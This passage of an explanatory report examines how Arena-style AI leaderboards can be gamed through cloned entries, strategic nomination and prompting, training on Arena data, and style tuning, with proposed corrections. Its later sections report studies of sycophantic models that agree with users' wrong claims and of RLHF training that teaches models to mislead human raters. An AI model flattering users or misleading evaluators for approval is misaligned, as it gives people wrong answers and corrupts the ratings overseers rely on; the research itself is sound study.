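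The two sides also disagreed about what share of the votes went to models that anyone can download. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and said the correct one was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defined the category. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for other downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

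Removals were harder for outsiders to follow. Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, without notice to their developers. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and to 88% and 89% of the models in the two open groups, a modest imbalance.

Removing a model can affect the rankings of those that remain, because its old battles still count while visitors' prompts keep changing. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with one kind of task common in the first half and another in the second. One model lost 90% of its battles against one rival on the first task but won 80% on the second. When they retired that model halfway through, the order of all four models changed.

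The simulation shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but the researchers chose its sharp reversal between tasks to make the problem visible. They did not measure how much removals had changed Arena's real leaderboard.

### What Arena changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. Arena's rules from autumn 2026 follow one of them fully and another in part.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in autumn 2026 |
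|---|---|
| Publish every private score, with no withdrawals | Only the developer gets the score, and it may withdraw a version during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No quota |
| Show the least certain pairs of models more often | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
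| List all retired models | A public list, which LMArena introduced in June 2025 |

Arena also began to warn readers about scores from private testing. Under rules LMArena published in May 2025, a score was labeled "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, although luck alone could have raised its score by 10 points.

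Arena broadened the rule in September 2025, according to its changelog. Any model that its developer has tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" label after release until it has "enough" fresh votes, a number Arena no longer specifies. The label addresses lucky scores from testing, but developers can still gain an advantage by choosing among different versions.

Also in July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to votes on pairs of models that are matched often. According to its rules, this keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears. However, it cannot make the scores equally precise, and it does not give every developer the same number of prompts.

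### Entering the same model twice

Arena's "preliminary" label has no effect on a developer that openly releases near copies of one model under different names. Hays and colleagues studied this strategy under conditions that favour Arena. In their analysis, all voters share the same preferences, the Bradley-Terry model describes those preferences perfectly, and every pair of models gets the same number of votes. The developer wants to come first in the whole table or in a smaller one that matters to it, such as the table of downloadable models.

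A clone gives the developer a second chance at a lucky score, which always helps. It is also a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the original because Arena calculates all the scores together. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect on the original becomes small when there are many models and many votes.

Their theorem follows from comparing the two. If there are enough models and votes, a developer gains by adding another copy of any model that has a real chance of coming first, unless the developer is already almost certain to win. Copying a model that has no chance of winning gains the developer nothing, because the copy has no chance either.

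In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one model, all equally good, and each has a 10% chance of first place. If one developer enters its model twice, its chance rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. With ten copies, it rises to 10 in 19, or 53%.

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They added between one and five clones of each model and recorded the rank of the best copy. Some models rose seven places or more with a single clone. On the leaderboards for programming, expert questions and long conversations, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, one clone raised some models by an average of about eight places.

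Clones helped much less in the main text table, which had more votes for each pair of models. They also did little for the very best models, since a model that never falls below third place can gain at most two places. Clones worked best for models in a crowded part of the table, where a few lucky points move a model past many others. Arena's published range of ranks would show how uncertain such a climb is, but people who read only the ranks would take it as real.

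### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues also designed a method that removes most of the advantage, called You-Rank-We-Rank. It does not require Arena to work out which models are clones, which would be difficult because companies keep the details of their models secret. It has three steps:

1. Each developer ranks its own models, from best to worst, before seeing the results.
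2. The platform collects votes and calculates the usual scores.
3. The platform lowers any model's score that is higher than the score of a model its developer ranked above it, until the two are equal.

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, North and South, each with a true score of 1,500. The developer has to rank one higher and chooses North. By chance, one copy scores 1,506 and the other 1,494, and each is equally likely to get the higher score.

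| Lucky copy | North's score | South's score | South after correction | Developer's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,506 | 1,494 | 1,494 | 1,506 |
| South | 1,494 | 1,506 | 1,494 | 1,494 |

The developer's best score averages 1,500, the same as a single copy would get. Without the correction, its best score would be 1,506 both times. The method works because the developer has to pick the winner before the votes come in, and nobody can predict which of two identical models will score higher by chance.

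The formal guarantee is approximate. In a large table, a developer can gain little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, and the most it could gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair. Hays and colleagues also proved that the correction never increases the largest error in the scores if developers rank their models correctly.

In simulations where developers ranked the models correctly, the average gain from clones fell to about zero, though some models still rose by up to two places. The final order was also closer to the true one, even when developers made a fair number of mistakes in their rankings.

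The method has several weak points:

- **Dishonest rankings.** A developer may have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker downloadable one that could win the table for downloadable models. If it ranks them honestly and the closed model is unlucky, the correction pulls the other one down too. The developer can avoid this by ranking the downloadable model first. Correcting scores separately within each table removes the temptation, but then two models may appear in a different order in different tables.
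- **Uninformed rankings.** A developer may not know which of its models voters will prefer. Private testing can help it find out. The platform can also apply the correction only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, so that clear results from voters override the developer's opinion.
- **Clones entered one at a time.** A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one is lucky. The guarantee assumes that all models and rankings arrive before the votes, but Arena accepts new models all the time.

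You-Rank-We-Rank also does not resolve the disagreement over private testing. It corrects the scores of models that developers have entered in the ranking, but cannot correct for versions they tested and withdrew.

### Entering a model that hurts a rival

A developer can also help its model by entering a weaker one. As in the earlier example of models A, B and C, adding a model can reverse the order of two others because the Bradley-Terry model in effect ranks models by their average win rate. Fleisig and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect "strategic nomination".

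Suppose a leaderboard ranks 11 models by average win rate, and every pair meets equally often. Model A wins 55% of its battles and its rival B wins 57%, so B ranks higher. A's developer then submits a model that A beats 80% of the time and B beats 60% of the time. Adding one copy of this model brings both A and B to 57.3%. Adding a second copy brings A to 59.2% and B to 57.5%, so A ranks higher, even though neither model's win rate against any of the original models has changed.

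Fleisig and colleagues tested this on their Arena data. For each target model, they looked for the existing model whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies with the same battle results as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74.

Adding ten copies to a table of 55 models is proportionally the same as adding about 78 to Arena's November 2026 table, which would be easy to notice. Under its current rules, Arena also lists only models from their original developers, so a company could not enter copies of someone else's model. It would have to build and release models with the right weaknesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the formula than of an easy way to attack Arena's main table.

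Ordinary releases can have a smaller effect of the same kind. In the earlier test, removing a whole model family changed a model's rank by up to four places. The Claude family usually had the largest effect, and its strongest model had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Some models ranked higher because the data included other models from their own family. Claude 3 Sonnet gained two places this way. The gains from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families were larger than chance could explain.

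### Giving weaker models less influence

The simplest defence is to stop developers from entering many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the formula, based on a voting rule used in the Pacific island state of Nauru. Unlike the ordinary Borda count, which values every step up a voter's list equally, Nauru's rule gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, so the order of candidates near the bottom matters little. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier research which found that politicians entered extra candidates tactically both in Nauru and in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary count, but that this seemed far less effective in Nauru.

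To adapt the rule, the researchers first order the models by their head-to-head results. They then multiply each model's wins by

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

where r is the model's place in that order and β sets the strength of the change. At β = 0, every win counts fully, as on Arena. At β = 0.75, a win counts as 1 for the top model, 0.625 for the second and 0.325 for the tenth.

| β | Largest gain from nomination | Average gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (1 = same order) |
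|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a value of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. If small gains matter, 0.50 looks at least as good, since it lowers both the largest and the average gain and changes the ordinary ranking less. At full strength, the method greatly raises the average gain.

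The weighting also favours models that are already ahead. Suppose the top two models are equally good and each wins 50 of the 100 battles between them. At β = 0.75, the second model's 50 wins count as only 31, and on those results alone the formula would place it 82 points behind the first.

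## Can the choice of prompts tilt a ranking?

A change in the mix of prompts can change a ranking even if the models, the voters and their tastes stay the same, because a model may be good at one kind of request and poor at another. Suppose Arena's visitors ask for only two things, programming and writing, and model A wins 56% of its programming battles against model B but 40% of its writing battles. Which model wins more battles overall then depends on how often visitors ask for each.

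| Programming prompts | Writing prompts | A's overall win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 52% | A |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% | Tie |
| 50% | 50% | 48% | B |

If the record contains 750 programming battles and 250 writing battles, adding 200 writing prompts is enough to erase A's lead, even if every vote is honest and careful.

No single mix of prompts is correct, because people need models for different work. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues studied more than 100,000 battles on Showdown, Scale's voting platform, and found that a person's profession affects both what they ask and which models they prefer. Lawyers, for example, mostly want help with drafting, while scientists and engineers mostly want problems solved. Someone must also decide how many questions each subject gets in an exam with an answer key, but the examiner makes that choice deliberately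 and can publish it, whereas Arena's mix depends on what its visitors type.

### What people ask on Arena

Programming makes up a large share of the prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that in mid-2025 about 26% of prompts involved code, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Slightly more than half were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from roughly the same period by topic and put software and AI at about 30%. They take this as a sign that developers are overrepresented among the voters.

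They also found 205 versions of one question, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, although the two responses often barely differed.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that Russian grew from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. A model strong in Russian would have gained from the growth in Russian prompts without getting any better.

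### Ranks by subject and language

Two models that look equal overall can be far apart on one kind of prompt. In data from 1 December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* scores Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 at 1,465 on general prompts. On the hardest prompts from expert users, Claude scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440. That 105-point gap means Claude would win about 65% of their matchups on these prompts.

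Jung and colleagues divided their prompts into 53 subjects. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. MiniMax-M1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. With so many models and subjects, luck will produce some large jumps, but it can't explain MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics. In other subjects, such as home maintenance, the order was almost the same as in the overall ranking.

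The evidence on languages is noisier. Moondra and colleagues ranked models within single language families and found that the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, so part of this movement must be chance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) calculates the uncertainty in the ranking of five older models. The estimated order changed with prompt length, but for long prompts the votes did not establish the order of several models.

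### Raising a model with honest votes

Someone who knows where a model is strong can send more prompts of that kind. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting, and tested it on the same Arena data as their other attacks:

1. They ranked the models separately in each of about 40 languages.
2. They picked the language in which the target model ranked highest.
3. They added up to 10,000 battles in that language, about 10% of the dataset, by copying the results of existing battles.

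The choice of prompts raised models by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 extra battles changed ranks.

The largest gains are probably partly due to luck. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, and 20 battles include only 40 model appearances, fewer than one for each of the 55 models. Adding 10,000 copies would repeat each result about 500 times, including the flukes. The researchers also found that models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation. A real attacker would collect new votes, so the flukes would mostly disappear.

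In a second, more convincing test, the researchers grouped prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, and models still rose by up to 14 places. These four traits can form at most 16 combinations, so the average group would have had thousands of votes.

The number of prompts needed, like the number of dishonest votes, grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Matching the effect of 500 battles in this dataset would therefore take about 46,000 battles on Arena's main text table. On a leaderboard the size of the dataset, the full 10,000 battles would cost about $1,700 in wages, at a minute per battle and $10 an hour.

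With strategic prompting, the attacker also doesn't have to recognise any model, which is the hardest part of vote rigging, or waste battles waiting for the target to appear. They read both responses and vote for the better one, so a test for dishonest votes wouldn't detect them. Login rules and limits on votes per account would still make the attack harder.

Arena could look for sudden changes in the prompts instead. A surge in Hungarian prompts would be easy to notice, but an increase in difficult mathematics questions would not. Arena would also have to decide whether a change came from an attack or from new users, since the share of Russian prompts grew fifteenfold without any cheating.

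Fleisig and colleagues then combined strategic prompting with strategic nomination. They added ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most, then added prompts that favoured the target. One model rose 45 places in a table that had started with 55 models, but only nine models gained more than ten places, compared with 23 in the researchers' strongest test of dishonest voting. The combined strategy would also require the ten added models and about a tenth of all votes.

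### Training on Arena's prompts

A developer can also fit its model to the prompts it receives through Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

Old prompts partly predict new ones. Among 197,217 conversations that Cohere's models received through Arena, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20%, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* similarly reports that 70% to 80% of prompts were new. Many of the repeats are trivial, so they are less useful to a developer than these figures suggest. In Arena's analysis, for example, 2.1% of all prompts were some form of "hi".

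To measure how useful Arena's data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team had selected from visitors' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the responses against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

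| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that the result is not reliable evidence about Arena, because ArenaHard uses a fixed list of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes.

That objection is right about the size of the gain. If human voters had behaved like GPT-4o, the difference between the first and last versions would be worth about 200 points of Arena score, and nobody has shown a gain close to that. LMSYS (2024) reported 89.1% agreement between ArenaHard and the human ranking, but that figure comes from comparing many different models. It doesn't show how far human votes would move for three versions of one model, trained on data from the same source as the test.

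The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model on other prompts from Arena, at least as judged by GPT-4o. A rise of 26 percentage points over 500 prompts is far too large to be luck. But the experiment doesn't explain the rise. The model may have learned the topics, or it may have picked up a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, which means getting better at one test without getting better in general. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. A stronger test would have been to have people judge the three versions on open-ended prompts from outside Arena.

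### When developers follow the most common prompts

If developers build for the ranking, the mix of prompts may eventually shape the models as well. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated this with imaginary models that each had a level of ability in several skills. In their simulation, one model's average advantage over another is

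sum over all skills of (share of the skill in the prompts × difference in ability)

If programming makes up 60% of what the prompts demand and writing makes up 20%, one unit of improvement in programming raises the average three times as much as one unit in writing. Over 32 simulated runs, models designed to get the highest rating specialised in whichever skills were most common at the start. Adding prompts chosen for how well they separated the models, as the makers of ArenaHard did, made the specialisation worse. The simulated developers cared only about the rating, so the simulation shows an incentive, not what real companies do.

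Liu and colleagues propose replacing the average with a three-player game. One player, the "king", picks a model, and a second, the "rebel", tries to pick a model that beats it. The third picks the prompt, and scores when one response is clearly better than the other. As in a maximal lottery, the players may choose at random. The method looks for an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own choices. A model's rating is the amount the king would lose by switching to it, so switching to one of the best models loses nothing.

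Copying a prompt 250 times does not change this rating, because the third player could already choose that prompt. However, a game can have several equilibria, and a simple rule for picking one might still favour options with many copies, so the researchers designed a rule that treats identical options as one.

They tried the method on 17 models and the 500 ArenaHard prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the leader, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Gemini fell well down the ordinary ranking with 250 copies added, but stayed first in the method's ranking with up to 500.

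The judge in this test was also Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers warn that it may have favoured its own responses, so its first place means little, but the contrast between the two methods still holds. The method is also hard to apply in practice because it needs every pair of models compared on every prompt. This small test took more than half a million judgements, and Arena has far more models and usually gets one vote per prompt. The game also gives little weight to prompts that the best models handle equally well, however often people ask them.

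### Removing duplicates and weighting groups

The simplest remedy is to limit repeats, as Arena's filter for common prompts does. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a version that kept at most about 25 copies of each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts. This limits repeated prompts such as "hello", but someone using strategic prompting can avoid the filter by writing a different question every time.

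Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. In the example at the start of this section, programming and writing would each count for half, and B would lead with 52%. Adding another 200 or 20,000 writing prompts would only make the writing result more precise.

Giving each group equal weight makes small groups a new target for manipulation. If one language has 50 votes and another has 50,000, each vote in the smaller group counts 1,000 times as much. With 40 languages, an attacker could control a fortieth of the ranking's total weight by sending a few hundred prompts in the rarest one. An evaluator can reduce this risk by merging small groups or setting a minimum group size.

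Fleisig and colleagues also propose a version of the Bradley-Terry model that needs no fixed groups, called kernel-smoothed Bradley-Terry. A program first measures how similar every recorded response is to every other, taking the prompt into account. Each response then gets

smoothed score = sum over all recorded responses of (e^strength of the model that wrote it × similarity)

and the predicted chance that one response beats another is its share of their two smoothed scores. In a large cluster of similar prompts, such as thousands in Hungarian, each response's score comes mostly from its neighbours. The two scores in a battle are then nearly equal, whichever models are involved, so each extra battle has less effect on the models' strengths.

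This should work against a cluster of similar but different prompts, but it seems less suited to exact copies. If the same two responses appear 100 times with nothing similar around them, both smoothed scores are 100 times larger, the predicted chance is unchanged, and the comparison still counts 100 times in the fit. A site would have to remove such copies separately. Fleisig and colleagues have proposed the method but not tested it on data, and they note that measuring all the similarities may take a lot of computation.

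### Who chooses the groups

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide which prompts belong together, and that decision can change the winner. Suppose the evaluator in the example splits programming into websites and data analysis, and A wins 56% of battles in both. With three equally weighted groups, programming counts for two-thirds of the result, and A leads again with 50.7%, although the votes haven't changed.

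Software can suggest groups but can't establish which grouping is right. Jung and colleagues had a language model arrange 400 small topics into larger subjects, then moved 13% of the topics by hand because the results were inconsistent. When LMArena changed the model that labels its prompts, the share labelled "instruction following" dropped sharply, mostly because the new model applied the label more strictly.

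One option is to let readers choose which prompts count. Arena publishes separate rankings for many subjects and, since November 2025, for eight groups of occupations. Jung and colleagues built a tool that goes further by letting users pick the kinds of prompt they care about, weight each one and see the ranking change. Someone building a tutoring app for teenagers could drop programming and give more weight to history and science. The researchers tried the tool with only ten people, all experienced with AI models. Narrow selections also leave fewer votes, which makes the confidence intervals wider.

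A single overall ranking still needs one set of weights, and the platform that publishes it has to choose them. The platform can't derive the weights from the votes, because the votes record which response people preferred and not how much each kind of request should matter.

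## What happens when models are tuned to please the people who vote?

A developer can raise its model's ranking by changing how the model writes, without tampering with the voters or the prompts. Voters may prefer a response because it is longer, better laid out, warmer, more confident or more flattering, and training a model for these qualities breaks no rule. The ranking becomes less reliable when these qualities win votes that should have gone to a more accurate response.

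### An error that few voters notice

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks how long cooked rice keeps, and two models give the same advice except that one gets the number of days wrong. If 20% of voters notice the error and the rest choose at random, the correct response wins 60% of battles.

Suppose the developer of the model that gave the wrong response now trains it to add headings and a friendly opening, and 60% of the voters who missed the error prefer its response. The correct response then wins only 52% of the votes. If just 10% of voters notice the error, the correct response wins 46% and the model that wrote it ranks lower. In this example, the two responses tie when one voter in six notices the error, whereas grading against an answer key would penalise the error every time.

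Voters can miss errors in a model's answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate several language models over three rounds, attributes such misses to plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking.

Training can make this worse. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare or rate a model's responses.
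2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their judgements.
3. The developer adjusts the original model until its responses score highly with the reward model.

If people often overlook errors but always see headings, the reward model will learn to reward headings more reliably than accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluators' top rating, an increase of 48%. On political questions, weasel words (vague phrases that avoid a clear claim) rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%.

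### Length, bold text and a cheerful tone

The most detailed recent figures come from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured features of the text voters could see when they voted. Their full analysis covers 127,092 votes on 116 models. It estimates how a response's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other response, after controlling for which models wrote them.

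| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Equivalent in Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 27 points |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 18 points |
| Length | +8.3% | 14 points |
| Headings | +6.8% | 11 points |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 6 points |

These effects are modest, but each is larger than the usual gap between neighbouring models at the top of Arena. It is unclear how much each feature contributes, because they tend to appear together. Bold text seemed to raise the odds by 27% when the researchers looked at it alone, by 19% alongside other formatting and by 11% in the full analysis. Vocabulary may also reflect substance, since a response that uses the right technical terms will repeat itself less.

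Tone matters too. In 2025 Arena used a language model to sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would be worth 100 points if one model were always very positive and its rival always neutral. This comparison doesn't control for which models wrote the responses, and the models that wrote the very positive ones may have been better. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke.

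### Taking style out of the scores

In August 2024 LMSYS introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from the scores. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, as before. Each d is a difference in style between the two responses, and each c is the weight that voters seem to give it. Without the style terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula written another way. The first version used length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the difference is

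d = (length of A's response − length of B's response) / (sum of both lengths)

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain why they divide the difference between two responses' lengths by the sum of those lengths. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens (the pieces of words that models write in) are about equally long, but the same 20-token difference makes a 40-token response twice as long as a 20-token one.

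The program estimates the strengths and the weights together. Suppose A and B meet in 1,000 battles. In 500 of them, A writes 600 tokens and B writes 400, and A wins 58%. In the other 500, both write 500 tokens and A wins 53%.

- The ordinary method sees that A won 55.5% overall and puts it 38 points ahead.
- When the lengths are equal, A's 53% corresponds to a strength gap of 0.12.
- When A writes more, d is 200/1,000, or 0.2, and A's 58% corresponds to a gap of 0.32. The extra 0.20 means that the weight for length is about 1.
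- Style control keeps only the gap of 0.12, so A leads by 21 points. It attributes the other 17 to length.

If A always wrote 50% more than B, these battles could not show whether voters liked A's length or its content. The program would have to use a length weight estimated from other models' battles, which is right only if extra length affects votes the same way for every model.

### How far the order changes

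In 2024, style control moved OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. When Arena added emoji and tone to the controls in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. The programmer Simon Willison had wondered why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, was only 20th (*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025).

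Compar:IA corrects for length and formatting by default, and visitors can turn the correction off. On 27 July 2026, the correction made a large difference to some of the 112 ranked models.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

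These are some of the best-known models on the site, not a random sample. In their own analysis, Zilinskas and colleagues found that controlling for all the features they measured moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.93. Style control mostly keeps strong models above weak ones, but it can change which strong model ranks first.

Arena publishes its tables for text, image understanding, web search and documents both with and without style correction. In August 2025 it made the uncorrected version the default for search, after noticing that style affects votes differently there. Showdown also corrects for loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

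### Style as part of a good answer

One objection to style control is that people want well-presented answers. Someone who asks for a condolence letter cares mostly about its tone. Headings help readers find the next step in a long set of instructions, and a response may be longer because it covers a case that the shorter one omits. In the example above, if A's 600-token responses won because they were more complete, style control took away 17 points that A had earned.

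Some evidence supports the objection. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much users liked each of 105 models. Models with higher scores on standard tests were more popular, but this link weakened by about half after the researchers controlled for the accuracy and style of the responses. More capable models therefore seem to win some of their votes by being more accurate and better formatted. The researchers controlled for both together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

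Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control brings a ranking closer to the results of tests with an answer key. They compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with several such tests, two of which covered at least 30 of the ranked models. The table gives the correlations for those two.

| Compared with | No style control | Formatting removed | All measured features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
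| Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests (38 models) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions (32 models) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Removing formatting lowered the agreement on all seven tests, although each drop was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with the Epoch index also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved the most on the live site. The result still counts against treating the corrected ranking as a measure of ability. Exam scores do not capture everything that makes a chatbot useful, but the agreement should have improved if style control mainly removed a distraction.

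Style control also oversimplifies by giving each feature a single weight. On Compar:IA, putting text in code blocks raised the odds of winning by about 13% for programming requests and lowered them by about 6% for writing requests. Across all requests the effect was close to zero, so style control would barely correct for it. The lack of correction may do no harm, because programmers have good reason to want code they can copy.

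Arena's style control adjusts only for features that somebody has measured. The 2024 version counted headings but not compliments, so any votes that a model won with compliments stayed in its score. A developer that no longer gains from bold text could train its model to sound more certain instead, and no published version of the method measures false certainty.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side. Researchers would have to show voters the same content in different styles to find out which ranking is more accurate. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run such randomised trials.

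### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, praise them and avoid correcting them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues measured its effect on votes in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using 12,759 Arena battles in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader rated each response on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the claim to openly endorsing it, and judged whether the claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time.

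The two responses were equally agreeable in 51.8% of battles. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. If agreeableness alone explained that win rate, a model that was always the more agreeable of the two would gain about 63 points.

Much of this preference for agreement is reasonable, because a model should agree with a user who is right. Agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong. The researchers measured the preference as the share of battles in which the winner was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

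| Kind of claim | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Correct factual claims | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries, designed to study differences in values. Its annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged wrong moral claims, while Arena's voters strongly preferred responses that agreed with them. The Arena result may rest on little more than 100 battles, but even then a gap of 23 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The contrast suggests that people's liking for flattery depends on who they are and what an evaluator asks them to do, but its cause is uncertain because the two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their voters.

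Experiments in which people talk to the models themselves have found similar results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

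In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how approval relates to accuracy by comparing four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth got no extra instructions. On ordinary exam questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had a simulated user keep arguing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

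In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three political questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the unmodified version. Participants also rated the accurate version as less respectful and less trustworthy.

People rated the more sycophantic versions about the same as the unmodified one, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage. The unmodified model already agreed with users' stated opinions between 72% and 80% of the time, while a neutral model would agree about half the time. A developer may therefore lose more votes by training a model to disagree than it would gain by adding praise.

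The study doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accurate version's instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone. They also rated it on questions of opinion, not on the questions where it was more accurate.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured flattery and agreement in models from several developers and found no substantial upward trend. Newer models should flatter more if votes push every developer towards flattery, but developers may be training against it while their users reward it.

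### Training a model on Arena's votes

A convincing wrong answer is harder to recognise than flattery, even when a reader is looking for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with an answer key, so they could check the raters' judgments as well as the models' answers.

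In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained one copy with a reward model built from Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's ratings of similar arguments. In the programming task, a different small model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. These tests stood in for the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

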